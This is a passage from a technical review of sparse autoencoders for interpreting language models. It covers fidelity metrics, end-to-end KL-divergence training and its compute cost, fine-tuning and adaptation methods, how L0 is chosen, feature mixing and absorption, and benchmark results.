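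The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the SAE reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. The increase in cross-entropy was 2 to 4 times as large. For SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

The harm came from the direction of the reconstruction, not from the shrinkage caused by these SAEs' L1 penalty. When Gurnee kept the activation's original direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, the KL divergence was almost zero. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original activation's length slightly increased the KL divergence. He also checked whether errors were building up across the text, because SAE errors at different tokens might reinforce each other while random ones cancel. Replacing a single token's activation reduced the KL divergence for every method, but at that token the SAE's was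 still more than twice as high as the random error's.

Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, but many others did far more. Tokens that were difficult at one layer tended to be difficult at others, but Gurnee found no correlation between a token's difficulty and its rarity.

He listed several possible explanations, including features too dense for L1 to represent, nonlinear features and too little training. He also suspected a problem with the random-error baseline. If activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 don't affect the model's output, about half of a random error's squared length falls on those other dimensions. If KL divergence is quadratic in the error, this would halve it. For this to explain a ratio of 4.5, about 78% of the dimensions would need to have no effect on the output, and the model would need to be equally sensitive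 to all the others.

A commenter on the post suggested an explanation more favourable to SAEs. Later layers may read activations along feature directions and filter out small disturbances. A random error spreads thinly over all these directions, so the filter removes most of it. An error concentrated along a few genuine feature directions can get through. An SAE with good directions but slightly wrong latent values would then do more harm than random noise. Gurnee thought the basic argument made sense but doubted it could explain why the harm varied so much between tokens.

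Lee and Heimersheim tested the baseline later in 2024. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. This concentrates the random errors in directions where activations usually vary. They reproduced the original gap when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but the new baseline's KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs across a range of L0 values. Using the difference between two real activations as the direction gave almost the same result.

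Engels and colleagues summarise this by saying that the effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious, because the match varied considerably between layers and they could not explain why. At least in GPT-2 small, the evidence no longer suggests that SAE errors are unusually harmful. It does support the concern that equal squared errors can do unequal harm, because changing only the direction of a random error, with its length held fixed, closed most of a two- to fourfold gap. The result also suggests that ordinary SAE training does little to steer errors away from the directions that matter, since its errors do about as much harm as random errors with a realistic spread. By contrast, SAEs trained on KL divergence itself have a high squared error but a low KL divergence.

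### What "loss recovered" hides

When the baseline replaces activations with zeros, loss recovered makes large differences in downstream loss look small. In the earlier example, where zeros added 8.0 to the cross-entropy, an SAE that added 0.2 scored 97.5%. An SAE that added twice as much, 0.4, would still score 95%, and one that added 0.8 would score 90%.

The problem is worst in the residual stream, where zeroing erases everything the earlier layers have contributed up to that point. Zeroing the output of a single attention layer removes much less. If that raised cross-entropy by 0.4 (an invented figure), an SAE that added 0.2 would score 50%, while one that did the same damage in the residual stream would score 97.5%. We therefore can't use these percentages to tell which of two sites has the more faithful SAE.

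Gao and colleagues propose comparing the language model with the SAE in place to a less well-trained model. The evaluator measures the cross-entropy with the SAE in place, then uses the known relation between compute and loss to find how much pretraining compute a model of the same kind would need to reach that cross-entropy. The score is this amount as a share of the compute used to train the original model.

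With an SAE of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the original cross-entropy is 2.0, the SAE raises it to 2.18 and zeros raise it to 12.0. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.18/10 = 98.2%. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also reaches 2.18, the compute-equivalent score is 10%. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to removing most of the training compute.

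This measure requires an estimate of how the model's loss falls with compute, which few researchers outside the developer have. It also compares only average loss, and a model with an SAE inserted may fail on different inputs from a model with less training. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still cites the 10% figure as a serious concern, and notes that researchers had not adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect the text a model generates.

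## Training on downstream loss, and what it costs

If squared error poorly measures how much an SAE harms the model's predictions, an obvious remedy is to train on that harm directly, though this requires running the language model at every training step. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs this way in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents as SAEs trained on squared error for the same rise in cross-entropy. Researchers have since mostly looked for ways to get the same benefit with less compute.

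### One end-to-end training step

The training code runs the language model on a passage of text and saves each token's activation $x$ at the SAE's layer, along with the next-token probabilities $p$. It then replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstructions $\hat{x}$ and runs the later layers again to get new probabilities $q$. The loss is the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ plus a sparsity penalty.

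The gradient of the loss passes back through the later layers to the SAE. The language model's weights stay frozen, because otherwise the model could adapt to the SAE, which would then describe a different model from the one under study. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, so the KL divergence at one token also trains the reconstructions at earlier tokens.

For a small reconstruction error $e = \hat{x} - x$, the gradient with respect to the reconstruction is $2e$ for squared error and, by the formula from the previous section, approximately $Fe$ for KL divergence, where $F$ is the Fisher information. Suppose the error is 0.1 in a direction with sensitivity 10 and 0.2 in a direction with sensitivity 0.1. The gradient is (0.2, 0.4) for squared error and (1.0, 0.02) for KL divergence, so training on squared error mostly corrects the second error, which has little effect on the model's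 output, while training on KL divergence corrects almost only the first.

### Three losses on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues compared three losses. The first is the classic one, with squared error at the SAE's own layer. The second replaces squared error with KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i$$

Here $\phi$ is the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the number of entries in the activation. The third loss also compares the activations at later layers with those in the original model:

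$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

The language model has $L$ layers and the SAE is at layer $\ell$. The vector $x^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ without the SAE, $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation there with the SAE, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new terms. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so this loss doesn't penalize reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

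End-to-end training replaces the proxy for fidelity, but all three losses still use the L1 penalty as a proxy for sparsity. These SAEs therefore still shrink their latent activations.

The researchers trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on about 410 million tokens of web text. The table shows three of these SAEs from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, halfway through the model, chosen because they raise cross-entropy by similar amounts. A live latent is one that was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

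| Fidelity term in the loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later-layer errors | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The pattern was similar near the start and end of the model. At layer 10, the ordinary SAE had an L0 of 162.7, while the two end-to-end versions had 62.3 and 70.2, again with similar rises in cross-entropy. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs at equal L0, between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions raised cross-entropy by less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's increase. Giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data, or a dictionary two-thirds larger, didn't noticeably improve it, so the extra compute alone doesn't explain the difference.

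However, the baseline was an L1-trained ReLU SAE. Gated SAEs also roughly halved L0 at many sites without end-to-end training, so the gain from end-to-end training could be smaller over a stronger baseline.

Braun and colleagues also ran an automated interpretability test, like those described earlier, on about 200 latents from each SAE. At similar L0, the version with later-layer terms scored about the same as the ordinary SAE. At a similar rise in cross-entropy, it scored higher at layers 2 and 6, but its L0 there was also about half the ordinary SAE's, which may have made its latents easier to explain. The conference version of the paper adds a test on subject-verb agreement, with inconclusive results.

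### Why KL divergence alone is not enough

The SAE trained only on KL divergence preserved the model's predictions but not the activations that normally lead to them. Its reconstruction error was much higher than the ordinary SAE's, both at its own layer and at every later one. The model may therefore have reached similar predictions by a different route, perhaps one it seldom uses on ordinary text. An SAE that works this way is a poor guide to the original computation, even if its downstream loss is low.

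Two SAEs trained on KL divergence with different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Ordinary SAEs learned much more similar latents across seeds. Many different activations can lead to nearly the same output, so different solutions can have a similar KL loss, and the starting weights can determine which one training finds.

The later-layer terms helped with both problems. They brought the errors in later layers almost level with the ordinary SAE's, and two seeds gave similar latents. With these terms, a solution that produces the right predictions from the wrong intermediate activations has a high loss. L0 was somewhat higher than with KL divergence alone (36.8 compared with 27.5), although the rise in cross-entropy was lower. The terms also add another coefficient to tune. Braun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but to 0.05 at layer 10, and found the balance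 difficult to get right.

Part of the mismatch comes from shrinkage. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Shortening a reconstruction therefore lowers L1 but has little direct effect on the next layer's input. At layer 6, excluding the first token of each text, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were on average 92% as long as the original activations, compared with 31% for the SAE trained on KL divergence alone and 56% for the one trained with the later-layer terms as well.

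Shrinkage is still harmful despite the rescaling, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream at normal size. If an activation has length 100 and a later layer adds a vector of length 20, the activation is five times as long as the added vector. Shrinking the activation to 31 reduces that ratio to about 1.6. Shrinkage explains only part of the mismatch, though. Correcting for length greatly improved the explained variance of the end-to-end SAEs, but their reconstructions still pointed in less accurate directions.

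Some of what they left out had little effect on the model's predictions. At layer 10, the direction along which activations vary most is almost the same as the direction of the unusually large activations at the first token. At other tokens, the SAE with later-layer terms reconstructed this component badly, with a correlation of 0.26 between the original and reconstructed values. But replacing the component with its value from a different text changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions. The ordinary SAE reconstructed the component accurately and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from this direction, while the end-to-end SAE had two.

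### Where the extra cost comes from

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training on GPT-2 small. The multiple depended on the layer:

| Layer | Squared error | KL divergence | KL divergence and later-layer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min |

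For an autoencoder at an early layer, ordinary training runs only the model's first few layers, while end-to-end training also has to go through all the remaining layers twice, once forwards and once backwards. The difference is smaller near the end of the model. The loss terms that compare later-layer activations add almost no compute, because the two forward passes already produce those activations.

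According to Karvonen, end-to-end training adds a second forward pass and a backward pass through the language model. The original forward pass also can no longer stop at the SAE's layer, because the loss depends on the final probabilities.

Researchers who train several SAEs at one layer, for instance to plot fidelity against L0, can compute the activations once and use them for every SAE. But the second pass in end-to-end training depends on each SAE's current weights, so they can't compute it in advance or share it between SAEs.

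Finally, the training code can't shuffle the activations, because the later layers need whole passages in order. Each batch therefore contains long runs of neighbouring tokens that resemble one another. With stored activations, a batch can mix tokens from thousands of texts, which tends to give better SAEs.

For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates how much these costs add to the work of collecting activations. He counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so two forward passes and one backward pass cost four times as much as a single forward pass. Stopping halfway would have saved a factor of two, and sharing the activations a factor of six:

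$$4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$$

This is an upper limit, because the second forward pass can start at the SAE's layer and the backward pass can end there. A backward pass also takes less compute when the weights are frozen, because it computes gradients only for the activations. With these reductions, end-to-end training takes the compute of about two full forward passes per token instead of four, and the multiple drops to 24.

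The multiple for a whole training run is lower still, because training the SAE itself takes the same amount of computation under either loss. For example, an SAE with 65,536 latents halfway through Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 entries, has 0.3 billion weights in its encoder and decoder combined. We assume that the language model has 2.0 billion weights in its layers and 0.6 billion in the matrix that produces the logits. For each token, a forward pass takes two operations per weight. A backward pass takes another two per weight if the weights are frozen, or another four if they are being trained. The calculation leaves out the attention scores and the time spent moving data.

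| Billions of operations per token | Squared error, one SAE | Squared error, six SAEs sharing activations | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forward pass | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Second pass through the later layers | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Backward pass through the later layers | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Training the SAE | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 3.8 | 2.1 | 13.4 |

End-to-end training takes about 3.5 times as many operations as training a single SAE on squared error, and about 6 times as many as training one of six that share activations. The multiple depends just as much on the size of the SAE. With 16,384 latents, the second multiple rises to about 15, because the language model accounts for nearly all the operations. With a million latents, it falls to about 1.4. A figure such as 48 therefore applies to the part of the computation that grows most, while total computation could increase anywhere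 from slightly to more than tenfold.

### Fine-tuning at the end of training

Karvonen proposes training on squared error for most of the run and adding KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of the tokens in a typical run. For the rest of training, the model only has to run up to the SAE's layer, and its activations can be shuffled and used to train several SAEs at once.

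Adding the new term causes a problem of scale. Karvonen found that squared error was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. A fixed coefficient that works at one layer could be far off at another. He therefore recomputes the coefficient for each batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

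If a batch has a squared error of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.01, $\alpha$ is 200 and both terms equal 2.0. The total loss is also 2.0, the same as with squared error alone, so a sparsity coefficient chosen for the first phase should still suit the second.

The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ would equal the squared error, and KL divergence would have no influence. With $\alpha$ held constant, a 1% reduction in KL divergence lowers the loss by as much as a 1% reduction in squared error. L0 still drifted somewhat in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen added a rule that raises or lowers the sparsity coefficient by 0.1% per step to bring L0 back to its target.

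This short phase closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the SAE in place. Karvonen also compared it with full end-to-end training, using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens in total. At $k$ = 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat the end-to-end ones on cross-entropy. At $k = 20$ they did worse and were still improving when training stopped, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer second phase or a different learning rate.

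At $k = 160$, even the SAE trained only on squared error did about as well as the end-to-end SAE or slightly better, though fine-tuning still improved the cross-entropy. The large advantage that Braun and colleagues found over L1-trained SAEs therefore doesn't hold for every design and sparsity level.

The fine-tuned runs took about half as long as the end-to-end runs, even without stopping early or sharing activations in the first phase. The operation counts above give a similar saving of about 45% for that setup, and about 80% with both early stopping and shared activations. Karvonen expects a saving of more than 90% in some common settings, which is plausible when the language model is large compared with the SAE.

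Much of the avoidable downstream loss in an SAE trained on squared error seems to come from a simple error that several methods can correct, rather than from the SAE having learned the wrong features. This would partly explain why fine-tuning needs so few tokens. Karvonen added a small correction after the SAE, either a low-rank linear map or a small neural network, and trained only that correction. Each version achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE, but added little to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the SAE itself with only rank-2 changes to its weight matrices still gave more than half the gain.

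When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, cross-entropy was virtually the same as with the combined loss of KL divergence and squared error, but squared error was much worse. Including squared error in the second phase therefore keeps activations closer to the originals with little effect on downstream loss. The later-layer terms used by Braun and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

Lower downstream loss did not consistently improve scores on SAEBench. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from that suite for 15 million tokens and found that the results depended on the design:

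| Test | ReLU SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept with a single latent | Better | Little consistent change |
| Changing one attribute of a subject without affecting others | Better | Worse |
| Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier | Worse | Better |

The changes were larger for ReLU SAEs. Karvonen suggests that they had more room to improve because they started with worse reconstructions and are subject to shrinkage. In a separate comparison, SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower than the others on several tests, despite a similar cross-entropy. This may be because they learned different latents. The lack of shuffling could also be responsible, although using 32 passages per batch instead of two made little difference during fine-tuning.

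Google DeepMind has since used the method in a public release. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned what they call "a select few" of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in this way, with an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's loss, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training on squared error.

Other additions to squared error have had less effect on KL divergence. Deshpande's term, which protects linear predictions made from the activation, lowered it by 1.0%, 2.6% and 2.2% in his three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, although he had not designed the experiment to show an improvement. The term also didn't concentrate known concepts into fewer latents.

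### Adapting the language model instead

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, reverse the roles. They freeze a trained SAE and adjust the language model around it to lower the same KL divergence. To keep this cheap they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$Wx + ABx$$

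A 2,304 × 2,304 matrix has about 5.3 million entries. If $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, they have about 295,000 entries between them, and training changes only these.

They tested this on the JumpReLU SAEs of the first Gemma Scope release, for language models of up to 27 billion parameters. After 15 million tokens of training, the method closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. For these SAEs they adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers would have changed the SAE's input, and training could then have lowered the loss by making more latents active. TopK SAEs don't have this problem, because $k$ fixes L0.

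Adaptation was also much faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma 2 2B, Chen and colleagues trained a TopK SAE and then adapted the model, reaching a cross-entropy of 2.57 in about 12 hours. An end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach the same loss. For a target of 2.60, the times were 12 and 37 hours, so the speed-up depends heavily on the target. On Llama 3.2 1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model. End-to-end training had not fully converged on either model, and a better learning rate might have made it faster.

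Adaptation can also correct for several SAEs at once, whose errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78. This is useful for tracing how latents at different layers affect one another.

Training the adapted model on KL divergence brought its later activations slightly closer to the original model's, on average, than they were before adaptation. With end-to-end SAEs, training on KL divergence had instead led the model to compute its output through different later activations. Adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, which again suggests a simple error. However, the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

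The main objection to adapting the language model is that the researcher then studies a different model from the original. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules out the method for some purposes, but point out that inserting an SAE already changes the model's behaviour and that adaptation reduces the change. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Where both methods are possible, fine-tuning the SAE gives at least as low a loss and leaves the language model unchanged.

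### Using gradients to select latents or layers

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep squared error as the training loss and use the language model's gradient only to decide which latents a TopK SAE keeps. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's cross-entropy with respect to the original activation. Instead of ranking latents by their encoder sums $a_i$, the SAE ranks them by

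$$a_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\big)$$

The term $a_i\,|d_i \cdot g|$ estimates how much the cross-entropy would change if the latent were set to zero. The latents the SAE keeps still take their ordinary values.

Suppose two latents have encoder sums of 1.0 and 0.9, and $|d_i \cdot g|$ is $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for the first and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the second. With $\beta = 10^5$, the value used on GPT-2 small, their scores are 2.0 and 3.6, so the second ranks higher despite its smaller sum. Only the selected latents receive a gradient from the squared error, so training improves the directions that matter more to the predictions.

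At equal L0, these SAEs raised downstream cross-entropy loss slightly less than TopK SAEs did and had about the same squared error. They also had fewer dead latents (34% compared with 43% at an L0 of 32), although training lasted only about 14 million tokens. The clearest difference was in steering, adding a latent's direction to an activation to change the output. On average, a latent from one of these SAEs raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as a TopK latent did. Chen and colleagues object that this test doesn't follow best practice for evaluating steering.

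The method avoids the second forward pass but still needs a full forward pass and a backward pass through the later layers. For the Gemma example above, this takes about 10.2 billion operations per token, compared with 13.4 billion for end-to-end training. To reduce computation further, researchers could store each gradient beside its activation, shuffle both and share them between SAEs, because the gradient depends on the original activation and not on the SAE. End-to-end gradients can't be reused this way. Olmo and colleagues found no significant increase in computation over TopK on GPT-2 models.

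Running a trained SAE of this kind also requires the gradient, which adds computation and creates a conceptual problem. Cross-entropy depends on the token that actually came next, so the choice of latents does too. The code can therefore carry some information about that token that the original activation did not contain, and this may contribute to the lower downstream loss.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients to choose a layer for each token. It estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if each layer's activation were replaced with zeros, then trains one TopK SAE on the activations from each token's highest-scoring layer. The training loss is still a form of squared error. On Llama 3.2 1B with $k = 64$, inserting the reconstructions lowered the model's cross-entropy by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by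 0.10. Zeng and colleagues conclude from intervention tests and a comparison with KL fine-tuning that the improvement comes from the choice of activations, not the SAE's architecture.

A cross-entropy below the original model's is not evidence of greater fidelity. The evaluation also uses the true next token to choose the layer where the SAE is inserted, although Zeng and colleagues point out that the activation itself comes from an ordinary forward pass and contains no information about that token.

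## Whether a better L0 and downstream loss mean better features

Researchers can compute L0 and downstream loss for any SAE, but nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Low scores on both are useful in themselves, because they mean that a few latents account for most of the model's predictions. They don't show that each latent corresponds to a feature. The most direct tests of whether latents correspond to features use artificial activations, which experimenters build from features they choose.

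### The case for downstream loss and the Goodhart objection

Braun and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on squared error may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the model's computation. They therefore want SAEs to explain as much of the model's behaviour as possible with few latents. Downstream loss matters whatever the latents represent, because an SAE that fails to explain much of the behaviour may also miss the features a researcher is looking for.

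The objection comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Finding the model's features is only one way for training to lower the loss. Braun and colleagues added later-layer terms to KL divergence, which largely prevented one of the other ways. But these terms can't stop an SAE from reconstructing activations well with the wrong set of directions, which a limit on L0 can encourage.

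### How too low an L0 mixes two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with too few active latents lowers its error by mixing correlated features. For example, two features might have perpendicular directions, $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, and strength 1 when present. Half of the activations contain both, a tenth contain only the first, a tenth only the second, and the rest neither. Each feature is present in 60% of activations. If the features were independent, they would occur together in 36% of activations, but they do so in 50%, so they are positively correlated.

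Suppose the SAE may use only one latent per input, even though 1.2 features are present on average. It picks the latent whose direction overlaps most with the activation and uses that overlap as the latent's value. The correct dictionary has the two feature directions. The mixed dictionary keeps the second direction but rotates the first to $(0.8,\ 0.6)$.

| Activation | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
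|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50% | 1 | 0.04 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.056 |

With only one latent active, the correct dictionary must omit one feature whenever both are present. The mixed dictionary gives $(1.12,\ 0.84)$, which is nearly right. Its error is about nine times lower, although its first latent no longer represents a single feature.

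Gradient descent would find this solution even if it started from the correct one. If the first direction turns by a small angle $t$, the error on activations with both features falls from 1 to about $1 - 2t$, while the error on activations with only the first rises from 0 to about $t^2$. A small enough turn therefore always lowers the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, for two perpendicular features and one active latent, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the features as long as they sometimes occur together. They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when L0 is too low.

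If the SAE can use two latents, the ranking reverses. The correct dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, while the mixed one can't reconstruct $(1,\ 0)$ without giving its second latent a negative value.

An L0 penalty has the same effect as a fixed limit only when it is strong. The correct dictionary needs 1.2 latents on average, for a loss of $1.2\lambda$, while the mixed one has a loss of $0.056 + 0.7\lambda$, so the mixed dictionary has the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.112. As an earlier example showed, L1 can tilt directions towards each other even when the SAE is free to use both latents. L0 can therefore cause this problem when the target is too low, and L1 can cause it more generally. Replacing squared error with downstream loss doesn't solve it, because the mixed dictionary would still do better if the model is equally sensitive to both features and the errors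 are small.

### Experiments with the true L0 known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this on five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's. When they made the correlations negative, these latents took on a negative amount of the first feature's direction. When they removed the correlations, the latents did not mix features.

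Negative correlations could be a serious problem in language, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering the model with that latent would change both concepts.

A larger experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 again found every feature. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was affected, especially those for frequent features. An SAE built by hand from the true directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. A researcher using a plot of error against L0 to choose between them would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

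Whether L0 fell or rose during training also mattered. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents were still wrong at the end when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11. The mixed solutions have a lower error while L0 is too low, so training settles into them and doesn't easily move away.

### Looking for the right L0

A language model doesn't come with a known L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a sign of mixing that needs no labels. If many latents include parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more. The measure is the average overlap between all pairs of decoder directions:

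$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|d_i \cdot d_j|}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2\, \lVert d_j \rVert_2}$$

In the two-feature example, this measure is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.6 for the mixed one. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With the space reduced to 40 dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped too, it was still lowest near the true L0.

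The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a known concept from a few latents. On both models, the probing score peaked at an L0 of about 200, just above the range where $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply. They take this as evidence that most public SAEs are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

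The match is encouraging, but neither measure gives the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range and its minimum was not at 200, so a researcher without the probing scores could not have identified 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK on probing at high L0.

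### Feature absorption

Raising L0 can remove the incentive to mix features that tend to occur together. It doesn't help when one feature always comes with another, as "starts with S" always comes with the word "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that in this case an SAE can activate one fewer latent without increasing its reconstruction error.

Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of activations and a specific feature is present on 5%, always together with the general one. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. In the natural code, each feature has its own latent, so the average L0 is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. In another code, the specific latent's direction is the sum of both features, and the general latent stays inactive whenever the specific one is active. The average L0 is then 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An encoder can keep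 the general latent inactive in those cases by giving it a weight of 1 on the general feature and −1 on the specific one, so that their contributions cancel when both are present.

Both codes reconstruct every activation exactly. When the directions have length one, the second code also has a lower L1, 0.27 compared with 0.30, so its training loss is lower under either penalty for any positive $\lambda$. TopK has no penalty, but the second code leaves room among the $k$ active latents for another one. Downstream loss can't be used to detect the problem either, because an exact reconstruction leaves the predictions unchanged.

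Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four features, two of which had these frequencies. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one. When the second occurred only with the first, the first feature's latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, even though $\lambda$ was only 0.00003. They call this feature absorption, because the second feature's latent has absorbed the more general first feature.

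They then looked for absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of each word as a known feature. In one layer 3 SAE, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word "short" was active. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed its overlap with the "starts with S" direction, the effect disappeared.

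Absorption was more common in sparser SAEs and in wider ones. A wider dictionary improves the trade-off between L0 and error, so here a better score came with less reliable latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in JumpReLU, L1 and TopK SAEs, although they tested only a few L1 and TopK SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where a single absorbing latent has a dominant effect, so it probably undercounts absorption. It also doesn't work after layer 17, because the model has already moved the information about the letter to a later token.

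Absorption is the strongest evidence against sparsity objectives in general, because the misleading code is sparser by any measure. How much this matters depends on the use. An absorbed code describes the activation accurately and more briefly, and Chanin and colleagues suggest that the pattern of absorption might help reveal which features imply others. But a researcher who relied on one latent to detect deception or bias could miss cases and have no sign that the latent was incomplete.

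The same experiments weaken the case for recommending an L0 of 200 in general. Single latents detected first letters best, as measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall), at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. They missed more cases at lower L0 and gave more false alarms at higher L0. The best L0 therefore seems to depend on the concept, the layer and how many latents the classifier can use.

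### Benchmarks on language models

Human raters found at most small differences between SAE designs with clearly different fidelity at the same L0. SAEBench replaces such ratings with automatic tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes it as covering eight kinds of evaluation and more than 200 SAEs. The tests include sparse probing, automated scoring of explanations and the editing tests mentioned earlier.

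As Bal summarises the results, better scores on measures that need no labels don't reliably lead to better performance on these tasks. According to *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents by a greedy search, reconstruct well but do poorly on the tasks. Fine-tuning on KL divergence raised some SAEBench scores and lowered others. The scores vary a good deal between training runs, so small differences can't show which design is better.

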